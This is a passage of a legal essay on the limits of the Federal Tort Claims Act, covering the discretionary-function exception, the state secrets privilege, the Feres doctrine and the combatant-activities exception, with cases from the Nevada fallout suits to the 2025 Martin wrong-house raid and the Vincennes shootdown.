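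State law sometimes imposes a duty that cannot be delegated, which makes a party liable for its contractor's carelessness even if it chose and supervised the contractor well. Such a claim against the United States has two problems. The careless person is usually a contractor rather than a federal employee, and the government would be liable without any fault of its own, which *Laird* forbids. The widow in *Kropp v. Douglas Aircraft Co.* (1971) faced both objections when she tried to hold the government responsible for the training an aircraft company had given a jet's crew. The New York court held that owning the jet did not give the government enough control over the company, and added that the Act covers only negligence by the government's own employees or agents.

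A claimant has a better chance if federal employees kept some of the safety duties. The Western District of Washington contrasted the shipyard case with *Camozzi v. Roland/Miller* (1989), in which two workers fell through uncovered holes at a postal building site. The Postal Service had kept detailed safety duties under its contract, and the Ninth Circuit let the workers sue over the agency's failure to carry them out. The workers did not need strict liability because they alleged that the agency itself was negligent.

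Claimants cannot get around *Laird* just by asserting that someone must have blundered. The Fifth Circuit decided *Abraham v. United States* (1972) three months after *Laird*. A man had died when a Mississippi mill exploded and burned, and his family blamed a sonic boom. Since strict liability was no longer available, they argued that the Air Force had mismanaged the flight, and an Air Force colonel supported them with a sworn opinion. But he did not describe any particular mistake or link one to the boom. The pilot swore that he had followed his instructions exactly. The court ruled for the government without a trial. It also held that planning supersonic flights is a discretionary function, the question *Laird* had left open.

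The most useful substitute for strict liability is res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself," which lets a judge infer negligence from an accident of a kind that rarely happens when people are careful. It is still available after *Laird* because it is a way of proving fault. *Aviation Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, summarizes *Goodwin v. United States* (1956), in which a practice bomb from a Marine Corps aircraft sank a fishing boat. The owner could not prove what had gone wrong, but he won because such an accident does not normally happen unless somebody has been careless.

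In *Parcell v. United States* (1951), a farmer sued in the Southern District of West Virginia after a plane crash destroyed one of his chicken houses and damaged another. He argued both strict liability and negligence. The judge wrote that strict liability should count as a wrongful act, but Morrison notes that the judge decided the case because the government had failed to rebut the inference of negligence. Parker thought that applying res ipsa loquitur to a plane crash was "not very different" from strict liability, since investigators often cannot find the cause.

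The difference between strict liability and negligence matters when the government can explain the accident. At the argument in *Laird*, Justice Byron White asked about a plane that falls on a house because someone put a bomb aboard. Stone answered that the Act would not cover it, since no federal employee had done anything wrong. Under strict liability, the homeowner could at least argue that whoever chose to fly should bear the risk. Res ipsa loquitur would not have helped Nelms either, because every supersonic flight produces a boom, so the boom was not evidence of careless flying.

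## When can a victim win by proving carelessness?

*Laird* does not affect a victim who can prove that a federal employee was careless, but that victim still has to get past the discretionary-function exception. *Dalehite* made this look almost impossible, because the Supreme Court treated even the temperature of the fertilizer as a policy choice. Over the next four decades, the Court settled on a two-step test. The exception applies only if the employee had a choice about what to do and the choice was of a kind that public policy could influence. The most dependable way to defeat the exception is to show that an employee broke a specific rule.

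### From a lighthouse to a two-step test

In 1951 a tug ran aground on an island off Louisiana, and seawater ruined the fertilizer on the barge it was towing. The lamp in a Coast Guard lighthouse had gone out, and the owners blamed the Coast Guard for neglecting the equipment. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let them sue. The government had argued that nobody could sue over work that only governments do; it did not rely on the discretionary-function exception. Justice Frankfurter, who had dissented in *Dalehite*, answered that the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it ran one and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the lamp working.

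Some lower courts then began to separate planning from operations. Senior officials who designed a program were immune, but the government could be liable for the junior employees who carried it out. The Court rejected this distinction in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), which concerned two aircraft that caught fire, killing most of the people aboard. The victims blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for approving the designs and for relying on spot checks. The Court held that the exception covered both, including the work of individual inspectors. It explained that the exception depends on "the nature of the conduct, rather than the status of the actor" (quoted in the Tenth Circuit's *Allen v. United States*, 1987).

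Four years after *Varig* seemed to settle the matter in the government's favor, a unanimous Court let a family's suit continue in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he took an oral polio vaccine, caught polio from it and became almost completely paralyzed. His parents alleged that federal regulators had licensed the vaccine without getting test data that the regulations required, and had released a batch that failed the safety standards. The Court reasoned that when a federal statute, regulation or policy specifically prescribes what an employee must do, the employee has no discretion for the exception to protect. It added that when an employee does have a choice, the exception protects that choice only if it rests on considerations of public policy.

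*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) explained that second requirement, mostly to the government's advantage. Federal regulators had closely supervised a struggling Texas savings and loan, and its former chairman blamed them for its losses. The Court held that day-to-day management can involve policy as much as planning can, and that judges should ask whether a decision was "susceptible to policy analysis," not what the official was thinking. But the Court gave driving on an official errand as an example of conduct the exception does not protect, because a driver's choices about when to brake or turn have nothing to do with policy.

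### Three decisions at one plant

Suppose a federal agency builds a plant outside a town to make a new rocket fuel, and a tank explodes. The neighbors can prove that three careless decisions contributed to their injuries.

The victims object to the decision to build the plant at all. The discretionary function exception covers that decision because no law required the agency to build the plant, so officials had a choice, and they had to weigh military need against cost and danger.

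The neighbors also object to the safety margin. Engineers put the tanks half a mile from the nearest house, although a consultant had recommended a mile. No rule set a distance, and a longer one would have taken more money and time, so this choice is also open to policy analysis. The exception applies even if the engineer who chose the distance was junior and chose badly.

Finally, the plant's manual requires a technician to test every relief valve every 30 days. He skips the March test, a valve sticks and the tank bursts. He had no choice about whether to test, so the exception does not apply. The neighbors still have to prove that skipping the test was negligent under state law and that a test would have revealed the fault. But they don't have to show that he violated a statute, because a specific policy of the agency's own is enough. The Tenth Circuit cited *Aslakson v. United States*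 (1986) as a case in which another appeals court had allowed a claim that an agency ignored its established safety policy.

The result could change if the manual told him to test the valves "as often as practicable." The government would then argue that he was dividing limited time among many hazards, much as the FAA's inspectors were. The neighbors would answer that he forgot, and that forgetting a valve is more like neglecting a lighthouse lamp than allocating staff. If he ran the test on time but misread the gauge, the driving example should help the neighbors, because he would have used judgment but made nothing like a policy decision.

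An agency is immune if it follows a detailed safety plan, even a bad one, but may have to pay if it breaks the plan. An agency with only general safety goals has few specific requirements to violate, so the government's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague rules. The people who run a dangerous plant need precise rules, and it is hard to know how often the lawyers get their way.

### Why nobody has to have thought about policy

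Under *Gaubert*, the government does not have to show that anyone weighed the policy considerations that might have justified a decision. If it did, judges would have to reconstruct what officials were thinking, sometimes decades later, and officials would have to testify about it. The Tenth Circuit also quoted another court's warning that victims could then avoid the exception in every case by alleging that an official had failed to consider a risk.

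The drawback is that lawyers can supply a policy reason after the accident for something an employee did by mistake. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Martin v. United States* (2025) reports that nine federal appeals courts grant immunity for a choice that is only theoretically open to policy analysis, while the Third Circuit requires a real connection to the program's policy. The comment favors the Third Circuit's approach because the exception covers acts "based upon" the exercise of a discretionary function. It cites law professor Gregory Sisk's argument that an act can't be based on an exercise of discretion that never happened.

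That is a good argument, but the comment's quotation omits part of the exception, which also covers claims based on "the failure to exercise or perform a discretionary function." An official who never considered a danger has arguably failed to exercise discretion. Sisk's reading therefore works better for a careless act, such as driving to the wrong address, than for a warning that nobody thought to give.

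### The fallout cases

People who lived downwind of the Nevada Test Site sued over warnings of that kind. Between 1951 and 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons development, set off more than a hundred atomic bombs there in the open air. The President approved each series of tests. The AEC adopted plans for protecting and informing the public and assigned a radiation safety officer and an information officer at the site to carry them out.

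In 1979 people from southern Utah, northern Arizona and southeastern Nevada sued over cancers and leukemia that they blamed on the fallout. The case eventually had 1,192 named plaintiffs and covered about 500 deaths and injuries. Trying every claim would have taken years. *Allen v. United States* (1984), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, explains that lawyers for both sides instead chose 24 "bellwether" claims, typical ones whose results could guide the rest. Judge Bruce Jenkins heard 98 witnesses over thirteen weeks in 1982 and took seventeen months to write his decision.

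Jenkins found that the AEC had been negligent in how it monitored the fallout and in what it told the public. Judge Monroe McKay, who later heard the appeal, listed the main findings:

- The AEC took scattered measurements and never tracked the dose that each resident received.
- It gave radiation badges to selected residents only.
- It did not use the available instruments for measuring radiation inside the body, and it did not assess how much fallout people had inhaled.
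- It chose not to test milk, "in order to avoid arousing public concern."
- Its pamphlets and films were inadequate in both content and tone.

Causation was harder to prove, because a cancer caused by fallout looks the same as any other cancer. Jenkins wrote that he could not share the certainty of people who blamed the tests for every cancer in the region or for none. He asked whether the government had carelessly put an identifiable group of people at greater risk, and whether a member of that group had developed an illness consistent with the exposure. If the evidence connecting the exposure to the illness was strong enough, he could infer that fallout had caused it unless the government persuaded him otherwise. Of the 24 claimants, nine won and fourteen lost, and he left one claim undecided.

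Jenkins had avoided the discretionary-function exception by treating the failures as operational. The Supreme Court decided *Varig* the following month, and in 1987 the Tenth Circuit reversed all nine awards. The appeals court did not rule on the government's objections on causation, so no higher court approved or rejected Jenkins's method for deciding it.

Under Judge James Logan's opinion, the victims could win only by showing that someone had disobeyed an order, such as by failing to take a measurement the safety plans required. Congress had told the AEC to protect public health but had not specified how, so the plans were policy choices and therefore immune. That immunity also covered employees who followed the plans. The victims argued that the AEC had given the test managers "unfettered authority" over safety, but Logan replied that this only proved how much discretion the managers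 had. He found no example of a disobeyed order in a record with more than 54,000 pages of exhibits. He accepted that the government could probably have made better plans, but held that this did not make it liable.

In a policy report, the AEC had also accepted responsibility for reimbursing losses caused by radiation. Logan held that this did not help either, because an agency cannot waive an immunity that Congress has kept.

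McKay agreed with the result but plainly disliked it. He wrote that *Varig* had made the FTCA "largely a false promise" except in minor accidents and perhaps some medical cases. He also explained more carefully than Logan did why the AEC's failures involved policy. Officials had to decide how to inform people without frightening them, and how to divide a limited staff and budget. The decision about milk is some of the worst evidence against the AEC, but it is also good evidence that the AEC was weighing the risk of public alarm, which is the kind of judgment the exception protects.

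The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988, several months before it decided *Berkovitz*. *Berkovitz* would probably not have saved the claims, since the Tenth Circuit had already looked for a broken rule. McKay thought only Congress could help the victims, and Congress later created a compensation program for some of them. Claimants may also face the exception when the government does not raise it. In *Roberts v. United States* (1989), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada said he had to consider the exception anyway because it limits the court's jurisdiction.

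### The wrong house in Atlanta

Sometimes an employee makes an obvious mistake that no written rule forbids. In *Martin v. United States*, FBI agents raided a house near Atlanta when their warrants were for a house on another street, three houses away.

In 1973 federal narcotics agents made a similar mistake, breaking into the homes of two innocent families in Collinsville, Illinois. The next year Congress changed the intentional-tort exception so that people could sue over assault, false arrest and several other wrongs by federal law enforcement officers. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia, had read this change as overriding the discretionary-function exception too. But it had also let the government use the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law prevail over state law, as a defense when an officer's actions furthered federal policy and could reasonably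 be seen as lawful.

On June 12, 2025, the Supreme Court rejected both positions. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that the Supremacy Clause rarely matters in these suits because the FTCA adopts state law as the standard of liability. The family could continue, but the discretionary-function exception could now bar any of their claims. Gorsuch did not decide whether that exception covers wrong-house raids. He acknowledged that lower courts disagreed about the exception but said the question went beyond the two the Court had agreed to hear, SCOTUSblog reported.

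Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, went further in a concurrence. She accepted that officers always have some discretion when carrying out a warrant, but she doubted that the lead agent, Lawrence Guerra, had made any policy judgment by going to the wrong house. She thought the Eleventh Circuit had ignored half of the test by applying the exception whenever no federal law specifically prescribed what to do. She also thought courts should remember the Collinsville raids when interpreting the exception, since Congress would have achieved little if the exception barred suits over the same kind of mistake.

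The case returned to the Eleventh Circuit, which heard argument in March 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *‘It’s very hard.’ FBI raid on Atlanta family stumps federal judge* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Aaron Ross, defended the raid partly by saying that the FBI had no policy on how agents should identify an address and that the agents had to work quickly and covertly in the dark. Judge Adalberto Jordan told him that relying on a GPS device and memory did not seem "policy-based." But Jordan also said that his court had published more than 60 decisions on the exception, some of which could not be reconciled.

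On October 7, 2026, a three-judge panel ruled that the government was immune but that the family could pursue Guerra personally for violating the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. According to CBS News' *Appeals court allows Atlanta family to pursue FBI agent over mistaken raid*, the panel held that a reasonable jury could find that he had not made a reasonable effort to avoid the error. The street sign and house number were visible, and Guerra later threw away the GPS device he blamed for the mistake.

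The panel said it was applying its precedents "reluctantly." Jordan called them "a mess" in a separate opinion that both of his colleagues joined, according to RedState's *FBI Agent Loses Immunity Over Wrong-House Raid* (2026). He asked whether an agency really has to write down a requirement to raid the correct house. All three judges urged the full court to reconsider. The family's lawyers at the Institute for Justice plan to request a rehearing, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta family can sue FBI agent over wrong-house raid, court rules*. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Martin v. United States Brief* supports one.

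Jordan and Sotomayor have the better argument under *Gaubert*. Deciding how long to watch a house before a dangerous raid could involve policy, because waiting might expose the agents or let the suspect escape. Looking at the number on a mailbox is closer to braking at a red light. The government's strongest reply is that speed and secrecy could have justified a quicker check, and that *Gaubert* does not require proof that Guerra thought about either. But judges who accept that reply here could accept it for almost any hurried mistake, including the technician's misread gauge.

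### Can an official have discretion to violate the Constitution?

The family also argued that Guerra could not have had discretion to conduct an unconstitutional search. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question agree that nobody has discretion to violate the Constitution, but the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits disagree. A claimant who wins this argument still sues under state tort law, and the constitutional violation only removes the government's immunity.

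The Eleventh Circuit adopted its position in *Shivers v. United States* (2021), a prisoner's suit over an injury he blamed on federal prison staff. Prison Legal News' *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Immunity of Federal Prison Guards Under FTCA* notes that the panel was divided and that eight other appeals courts had ruled the other way. The majority stressed that the exception applies even when officials abuse their discretion, and that Congress could have excluded unconstitutional acts but did not.

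The *Harvard Law Review* replies that officials have no discretion to act unconstitutionally, so an unconstitutional act is not an abuse of discretion. It adds that under *Berkovitz* the exception does not protect an employee who violates a specific regulation, and that it would be odd if it protected one who violates the Constitution.

The comparison with a manual only partly holds, because *Berkovitz* depends on a rule that specifically prescribes what to do. A ban on "unreasonable" searches leaves an officer many lawful options, much as the order to protect public health left the AEC many ways to run a safety program. Still, most of the courts seem right that having several lawful options does not give an officer discretion to choose an unlawful one. Their rule would help people whom federal officers search or imprison much more than it would help the victims of an explosion, because most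 careless accidents do not violate the Constitution.

### Proof in a secret program

A victim who has to show that the government broke a rule needs to know what the rules were. The fallout plaintiffs had access to internal AEC memoranda that the government had only recently declassified, about twenty years after the last open-air test in the case. The government may refuse to release such evidence to people who sue sooner.

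In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers. Their widows sued under the FTCA and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the surviving crew. The Air Force refused, saying that disclosure would harm national security. The trial judge ordered it to show him the documents privately so that he could check that claim. When it refused again, he treated the government's negligence as established and awarded damages.

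In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three and created the modern state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. A judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would reveal military secrets. If the victim badly needs the evidence, the judge should examine the claim more closely, but if the evidence does contain military secrets, the government can still withhold it, however great the need. The judge may have to decide without reading the document, because the Court worried that even a private inspection could put a secret at risk.

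The Court thought the widows did not need the report, because the Air Force had offered to let the surviving crew testify about everything except classified matters. It also rejected a comparison with criminal trials, in which the government may have to drop a prosecution if it withholds evidence the defendant needs. In an FTCA suit the government is the defendant, and it has agreed to be sued only on certain terms. Justices Black, Frankfurter and Jackson dissented, and did so again three months later in *Dalehite*.

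The privilege removes evidence but does not give the government immunity, so a victim can still win with the remaining evidence. A judge might infer negligence from the accident itself, as in the practice-bomb case. But the judge still would not know which decision caused the accident, and the government could argue that the cause may have been a design choice or a safety margin that the exception protects. In a secret program, the manual that would show otherwise may be classified.

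The widows settled for $170,000 after the Supreme Court's decision. The Air Force declassified the accident report in the 1990s, and a daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. The report contained no details of the secret equipment, but it disclosed that the Air Force had not followed its own technical orders to install heat shields that reduced the risk of engine fires, and that the bomber was unsafe to fly without them. Under *Berkovitz*, that failure could have been enough to defeat the discretionary-function exception. The families went back to court, but in 2005 the Third Circuit refused to reopen the case. It reasoned that the Air Force might have been trying to protect information about the bomber itself, and so had not necessarily deceived the Supreme Court.

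## Can members of the armed forces sue?

Under the Feres doctrine, service members and their families cannot sue the United States for injuries "incident to service." The widows in *Reynolds* could sue because their husbands were civilian engineers. An airman's widow would have lost regardless of what was in the accident report. Proof that someone broke a safety rule can defeat the discretionary-function exception, but it does not overcome the Feres doctrine. A separate rule bars civilian federal employees from suing over injuries at work. Soldiers and staff are often the people closest to a dangerous federal program, so these two rules exclude many of the most likely victims.

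### A barracks fire and two operations

The Supreme Court created the doctrine in 1950, in three cases decided together. A soldier named Feres died in a fire in his barracks at Pine Camp, New York. His widow alleged that the Army should have known the heating plant was defective and had not kept an adequate fire watch. Another soldier, Jefferson, had an abdominal operation in the Army. About eight months later, after his discharge, surgeons operated again and found a 30-inch towel in his stomach, marked "Medical Department U.S. Army." The widow of the third soldier, Griggs, alleged that he died because Army surgeons treated him negligently.

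All three claims failed, and no justice dissented. In his opinion in *Feres v. United States* (1950), Jackson conceded that the FTCA's wording favored the claimants in several ways. The Act counts members of the armed forces among the employees whose negligence it covers, and the combatant-activities exception applies only "during time of war." Sixteen of the eighteen tort claims bills introduced in Congress between 1925 and 1935 expressly excluded service members, but the bill that became law did not.

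In *Brooks v. United States* (1949), the Court had let claims proceed for two brothers, both soldiers, whose car was hit by an Army truck. Jackson distinguished that case because the brothers were on furlough and under no orders. He gave three main reasons to think Congress had not meant to allow suits by soldiers on duty.

The first was that the Act makes the government liable only where a private person would be, and no private person can raise an army. Jackson admitted that a civilian doctor or landlord would be liable for similar carelessness, but he thought a court had to consider all the circumstances, including the soldier's military status. Three years later, in his *Dalehite* dissent, he was more willing to compare the government with a private company.

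His second reason was that the FTCA applies the law of the state where the wrong occurred. Soldiers go where the military sends them, so their compensation would depend on a location they had not chosen.

Finally, Congress had already provided benefits for injured soldiers and their families, usually without litigation. The FTCA had no rule for combining those benefits with damages, and Jackson took this as a sign that Congress had not expected soldiers to receive both. He calculated that Griggs's widow would collect more than $22,000 in benefits, while Illinois law capped damages for a death at $15,000.

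Later decisions weakened all three reasons. *Indian Towing*, the lighthouse case, rejected the idea that the government is immune whenever it does something no private person does. In *United States v. Muniz* (1963), the Court let federal prisoners sue, although prisoners, like soldiers, do not choose where they live. In *United States v. Brown* (1954), it let a veteran sue over treatment he received after his discharge, even though he was entitled to benefits.

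*Brown* also gave a new reason, that suits over military orders could damage discipline. By 1985 the Court was describing the arguments about state law and benefits as "no longer controlling," but it kept the doctrine.

### Nuclear weapons work

Theodore Lombard served in the Army at Los Alamos, New Mexico, from 1944 to 1946, working on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He alleged that he handled plutonium and uranium without protection and that the Army knew the risks and did not warn him. He said the exposure had made him ill and caused genetic defects in his four children, all born after the war.

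Lombard knew that *Feres* barred a claim over the exposure itself, so he also sued over the Army's failure to warn him after his discharge, when he was a civilian. MacKinnon, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected that claim too in *Lombard v. United States* (1982). He reasoned that because the Army had allegedly known of the danger from the start, its later silence continued a wrong that began during Lombard's service. Other courts rejected the same argument from a serviceman exposed to three atomic tests at Eniwetok Atoll in 1947 and 1948, and from another who had tested experimental clothing against mustard gas.

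A veteran has a better chance if the government discovered the danger only after he left the service, according to an appeals court decision that MacKinnon quoted. Oddly, this gives an agency that knowingly exposes soldiers to a hazard more protection than one that learns of the hazard later and says nothing. The judge in the mustard gas case explained that many exposures cause illness only years later, so little of the immunity would remain if every veteran could sue over the failure to warn them.

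Lombard's wife and children had never served, but they lost as well. MacKinnon held that their injuries stemmed from his, so their suit would raise the same questions about how the Army had treated him. Courts had already rejected birth-defect claims by the daughter of another Manhattan Project soldier and by the children of veterans exposed to Agent Orange, a herbicide used in Vietnam.

Veterans of the 1950s atomic tests at Camp Desert Rock, Nevada, lost in the Fifth Circuit's *Gaspard v. United States* (1983), although the judges accepted all their allegations as true. The civilians in *Allen* also lost, but they had a trial and could have won by finding a disobeyed safety order. Such an order would not have helped the veterans, because the Feres doctrine depends on the victim's connection to military service and applies no matter how badly the government behaved. For the same reason, a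 law that merely added strict liability to the FTCA would not have helped them.

### The secret LSD experiments

In February 1958, Master Sergeant James Stanley volunteered for what he believed was a test of protective clothing against chemical weapons. At an Army laboratory in Maryland, staff secretly gave him LSD four times that month to study its effects on people. He alleged that the drug caused hallucinations and memory loss, and that he sometimes woke at night, beat his wife and children, and remembered nothing afterward. The Army discharged him in 1969, and his marriage ended a year later. He learned about the LSD in December 1975, when the Army asked him by letter to join a follow-up study of the "volunteers."

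Stanley sued under the FTCA, but in 1981 the Fifth Circuit held that his injuries were incident to service. He then sued individual officials for violating his constitutional rights. The Supreme Court rejected this claim 5–4.

Scalia's opinion in *United States v. Stanley* (1987) also applied the "incident to service" test to constitutional claims. Stanley argued that a court should first ask whether his particular suit would harm discipline, since some of the people responsible might have been civilians. Scalia answered that to find out, judges would have to question officers about their commands, which would itself disrupt the military. He thought "incident to service" drew a clearer line. The majority did not decide whether secretly drugging a soldier is incident to service, because it treated the 1981 ruling on that point as final.

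In her dissent in *United States v. Stanley* (1987), O'Connor accepted the test but disagreed with the result. She wrote that experimenting on soldiers without their consent was "so far beyond the bounds of human decency" that it could not be part of the military mission. Justice William Brennan, also dissenting, said the government had treated thousands of citizens "as though they were laboratory animals," the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported.

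O'Connor's position seems right even if discipline is the main concern. Stanley did not know about the drug, so he had no order to obey or question. Letting him sue would threaten obedience much less than letting a soldier sue over an order to stand near a nuclear explosion. Her exception would require judges to decide which conduct is bad enough to qualify, but that is not difficult when the Army secretly drugs someone outside combat or training.

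### Scalia's attack on the doctrine

Five weeks before *Stanley*, Scalia had written that *Feres* was "wrongly decided." The two opinions can be reconciled. In the earlier one, he objected to judges adding an exception to a statute that allowed tort suits, and in *Stanley* he objected to judges creating a remedy for a constitutional claim that no statute allowed.

The earlier opinion was his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Johnson* (1987). Lieutenant Commander Horton Johnson, a Coast Guard helicopter pilot in Hawaii, was searching for a lost boat in bad weather in January 1982 and asked for radar help. Civilian FAA controllers took over guiding the helicopter, and it hit a mountain on Molokai, killing everyone aboard. His widow sued over the controllers' negligence.

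Justice Lewis Powell, writing for a majority of five, held that *Feres* barred the suit even though the people she blamed were civilians. He revived the reasons based on state law and benefits, and added military discipline, which he took to include loyalty to the service and the country as well as obedience. He also noted that civilian controllers take part in many military operations, so a court examining their work might also have to examine military decisions.

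Scalia, joined by three other justices, attacked each of these reasons. He argued that it made no sense to protect soldiers from unequal state laws by giving them "uniform nonrecovery." On discipline, he argued that if Johnson had crashed into a house, the homeowner could have sued and a court would have examined the same flight. He also doubted that morale improved when Johnson's comrades learned that his family would get a fraction of what a commercial pilot's family might win.

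The homeowner example is a strong objection to barring a suit over a civilian controller's mistake. It is weaker when a soldier sues over a commander's order, because people under that commander might start to treat orders as something to litigate. On fairness, Powell replied that the result of a lawsuit is uncertain, while the law guarantees benefits. He added that Scalia's preferred line would be just as unfair to a pilot misdirected by a military controller. Scalia admitted that the only merit of his line was that it kept a bad decision from applying to more cases.

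### Why the Court has left it alone

Since 2013, Justice Thomas has urged the Court to reconsider *Feres* in at least six dissents from its refusals to hear cases. In 2022, he was the only justice who wanted to hear the appeal of a widow who blamed her husband's death on contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a military base, according to Carolina Journal's *Thomas would have allowed Camp Lejeune widow to sue over contaminated water*. That same year, Congress passed a special statute for people exposed to the water.

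Thomas's dissent in *Carter v. United States* (2025) concerned Ryan Carter, an Air National Guard reservist who had elective neck surgery at a military hospital in 2018 while on inactive duty. The surgery left him paralyzed in all four limbs. The Fourth Circuit barred his malpractice suit, although a veteran could have sued over the same operation by the same staff.

Thomas also showed how little courts agree about what "incident to service" means. Appeals courts disagree on whether it covers a sexual assault by another soldier, or exposure to toxic chemicals in a service member's home on a base. They also disagree about technicians like Carter, who work for the military as civilians but must belong to the reserves. This disagreement undermines Scalia's defense of the test in *Stanley*, which relied on the test being relatively clear. Thomas advised lower courts to let a suit proceed unless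 a binding decision had barred one on nearly identical facts.

In November 2025 the Court declined to hear another case. Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck was riding his motorcycle home from an Air Force base in Missouri to have lunch with his family when a civilian federal employee, distracted by her phone, turned a government van in front of him. He died at the scene, and she pleaded guilty to criminal negligence. The Eighth Circuit barred his widow's suit because Beck was still on the base, on active duty and subject to immediate recall.

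In *Beck v. United States* (2025), Sotomayor agreed that *Feres* is hard to justify and called the result deeply unfair. But she voted against hearing the case because the Court is especially reluctant to overturn its reading of a statute when Congress can amend the statute itself. Congress has often considered bills to limit or reverse *Feres*. In 2019 the House passed such a provision, but the final law created a narrower scheme for malpractice claims.

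This is better evidence than the silence that Rehnquist relied on in *Laird*, because Congress was considering *Feres* itself and chose a limited remedy. It is still weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1946, as Scalia had argued in *Johnson*, and a bill can fail for many reasons. Sotomayor's argument is therefore a good reason to be cautious about overruling *Feres*, but not a good reason to extend it. Thomas pointed out that the Court could have ruled for Beck's widow without overruling anything, since Beck was off duty when he died, much like the brothers in *Brooks*. Only Thomas and Justice Gorsuch wanted to hear the case, which needed four votes.

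### What service members and civilian employees receive

Injured service members can claim disability benefits without proving that anyone was careless, and their families can claim if they die. Johnson's widow received $35,690.66 in life insurance, a $3,000 death gratuity and about $868 a month, normally payable for life. Benefits are more certain than damages but can be much smaller. Thomas cited a 2019 case in which a dead service member's family received $500,000 in benefits, although a wrongful-death award might have been $2 million to $3 million. Jackson had compared benefits with damages in 1950 and found the benefits more favorable.

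The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 allows payments for some malpractice by military medical staff. Claimants apply to the military under the Military Claims Act instead of suing under the FTCA. The payments don't cover a traffic death like Beck's or radiation exposure like Lombard's. A service member may also be able to sue a private contractor, as the soldier in *Hencely v. Fluor* did.

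The Federal Employees' Compensation Act pays civilian federal employees for injuries at work without proof of fault and bars them from suing the government over the same injuries. The effect is similar to *Feres*, but Congress wrote this bar into the statute. The veterans' benefits law has no such provision.

In his *Johnson* dissent, Scalia imagined a soldier delivering papers to a federal courthouse when a wheel on his government vehicle breaks. The accident injures him, his daughter (there on a school visit), and a U.S. marshal on duty. *Feres* bars the soldier from suing the government and the compensation act bars the marshal, but the daughter can sue for her own injuries. All three can sue the vehicle's manufacturer, which can then seek contribution from the government in the daughter's and the marshal's cases but not in the soldier's.

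## What recourse is there for harm done in combat?

The Feres doctrine covers only service members, so a civilian can sue when a careless soldier runs into her with an Army truck. But the combatant-activities exception, § 2680(j), keeps the government immune from "any claim arising out of" the "combatant activities" of the armed forces or the Coast Guard "during time of war." The leading case concerns an Iranian airliner that a Navy cruiser shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The victims' families lost in court, and the money the United States eventually paid came through diplomacy.

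### What the words cover

The phrase "arising out of" connects the claim to the fighting, regardless of how well anyone fought, so even proof that someone broke a safety rule makes no difference.

"Combatant activities" include more than shooting. In 1948 the Ninth Circuit defined them to include "activities both necessary to and in direct connection with actual hostilities," and suggested that supplying ammunition to ships in a combat area would qualify. The court relied on that definition in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the airliner case, where it also counted tracking an aircraft and trying to identify it.

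It is less clear whether this exception covers weapons testing. A trial judge relied on it in *In re Consolidated U.S. Atmospheric Testing Litigation* to reject claims over nuclear tests, and the appeals court affirmed. But he also relied on the discretionary-function exception, the foreign-country exception and the Feres doctrine, so the case is weak support for treating a test as combat.

The hardest question in *Koohi* was whether the United States had been in a "time of war", because Congress had not declared war on Iran. The court noted that the United States had fought in Korea, Vietnam, Grenada, Panama and Kuwait without a declaration. It held that a time of war exists when the executive branch deliberately commits American forces to "an organized series of hostile encounters on a significant scale" with another nation's military. The Fifth Circuit later followed *Koohi* in a case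 about the 1991 Gulf War.

This is a sensible result, but today's justices might not accept the reasoning. The Ninth Circuit relied on what "time of war" meant by 1992, while the majority in *Konan* asked what the Act's words meant in 1946. The older meaning might not help claimants much, since, judging by a 1947 law review note, the phrase was already considered uncertain when Congress passed the Act. It is also unclear whether the Ninth Circuit's test covers some conflicts, such as a single raid or a campaign against a non-state armed group.

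### How the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655

In 1987 the US Navy began protecting Kuwaiti oil tankers in the Persian Gulf from Iran, which was at war with Iraq. The cruiser *Vincennes* joined this mission in 1988. It carried Aegis, a computerized air defense system that could track many aircraft at once. On the morning of July 3, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter, and the *Vincennes* and a frigate, the *Elmer Montgomery*, attacked the boats.

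Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas a few minutes after that battle began and headed toward the ships. Iran's air force also used the airport. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew remembered with the ship's data tapes. The tapes showed an ordinary airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and sending the type of transponder code that civilian planes use.

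About three minutes after takeoff, a sailor reported a different code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Aegis never linked that code to the airliner. Fogarty concluded that the sailor had selected the plane on his console as it left Bandar Abbas but had not moved a separate setting that controlled the area from which the console received codes. The console kept receiving codes from near the airport, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Another crew member then labeled the airliner "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers.

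One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial plane, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, two crew members thought it was a flight carrying Muslim pilgrims. The *Vincennes* sent repeated radio warnings but got no answer. Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to monitor the civilian distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

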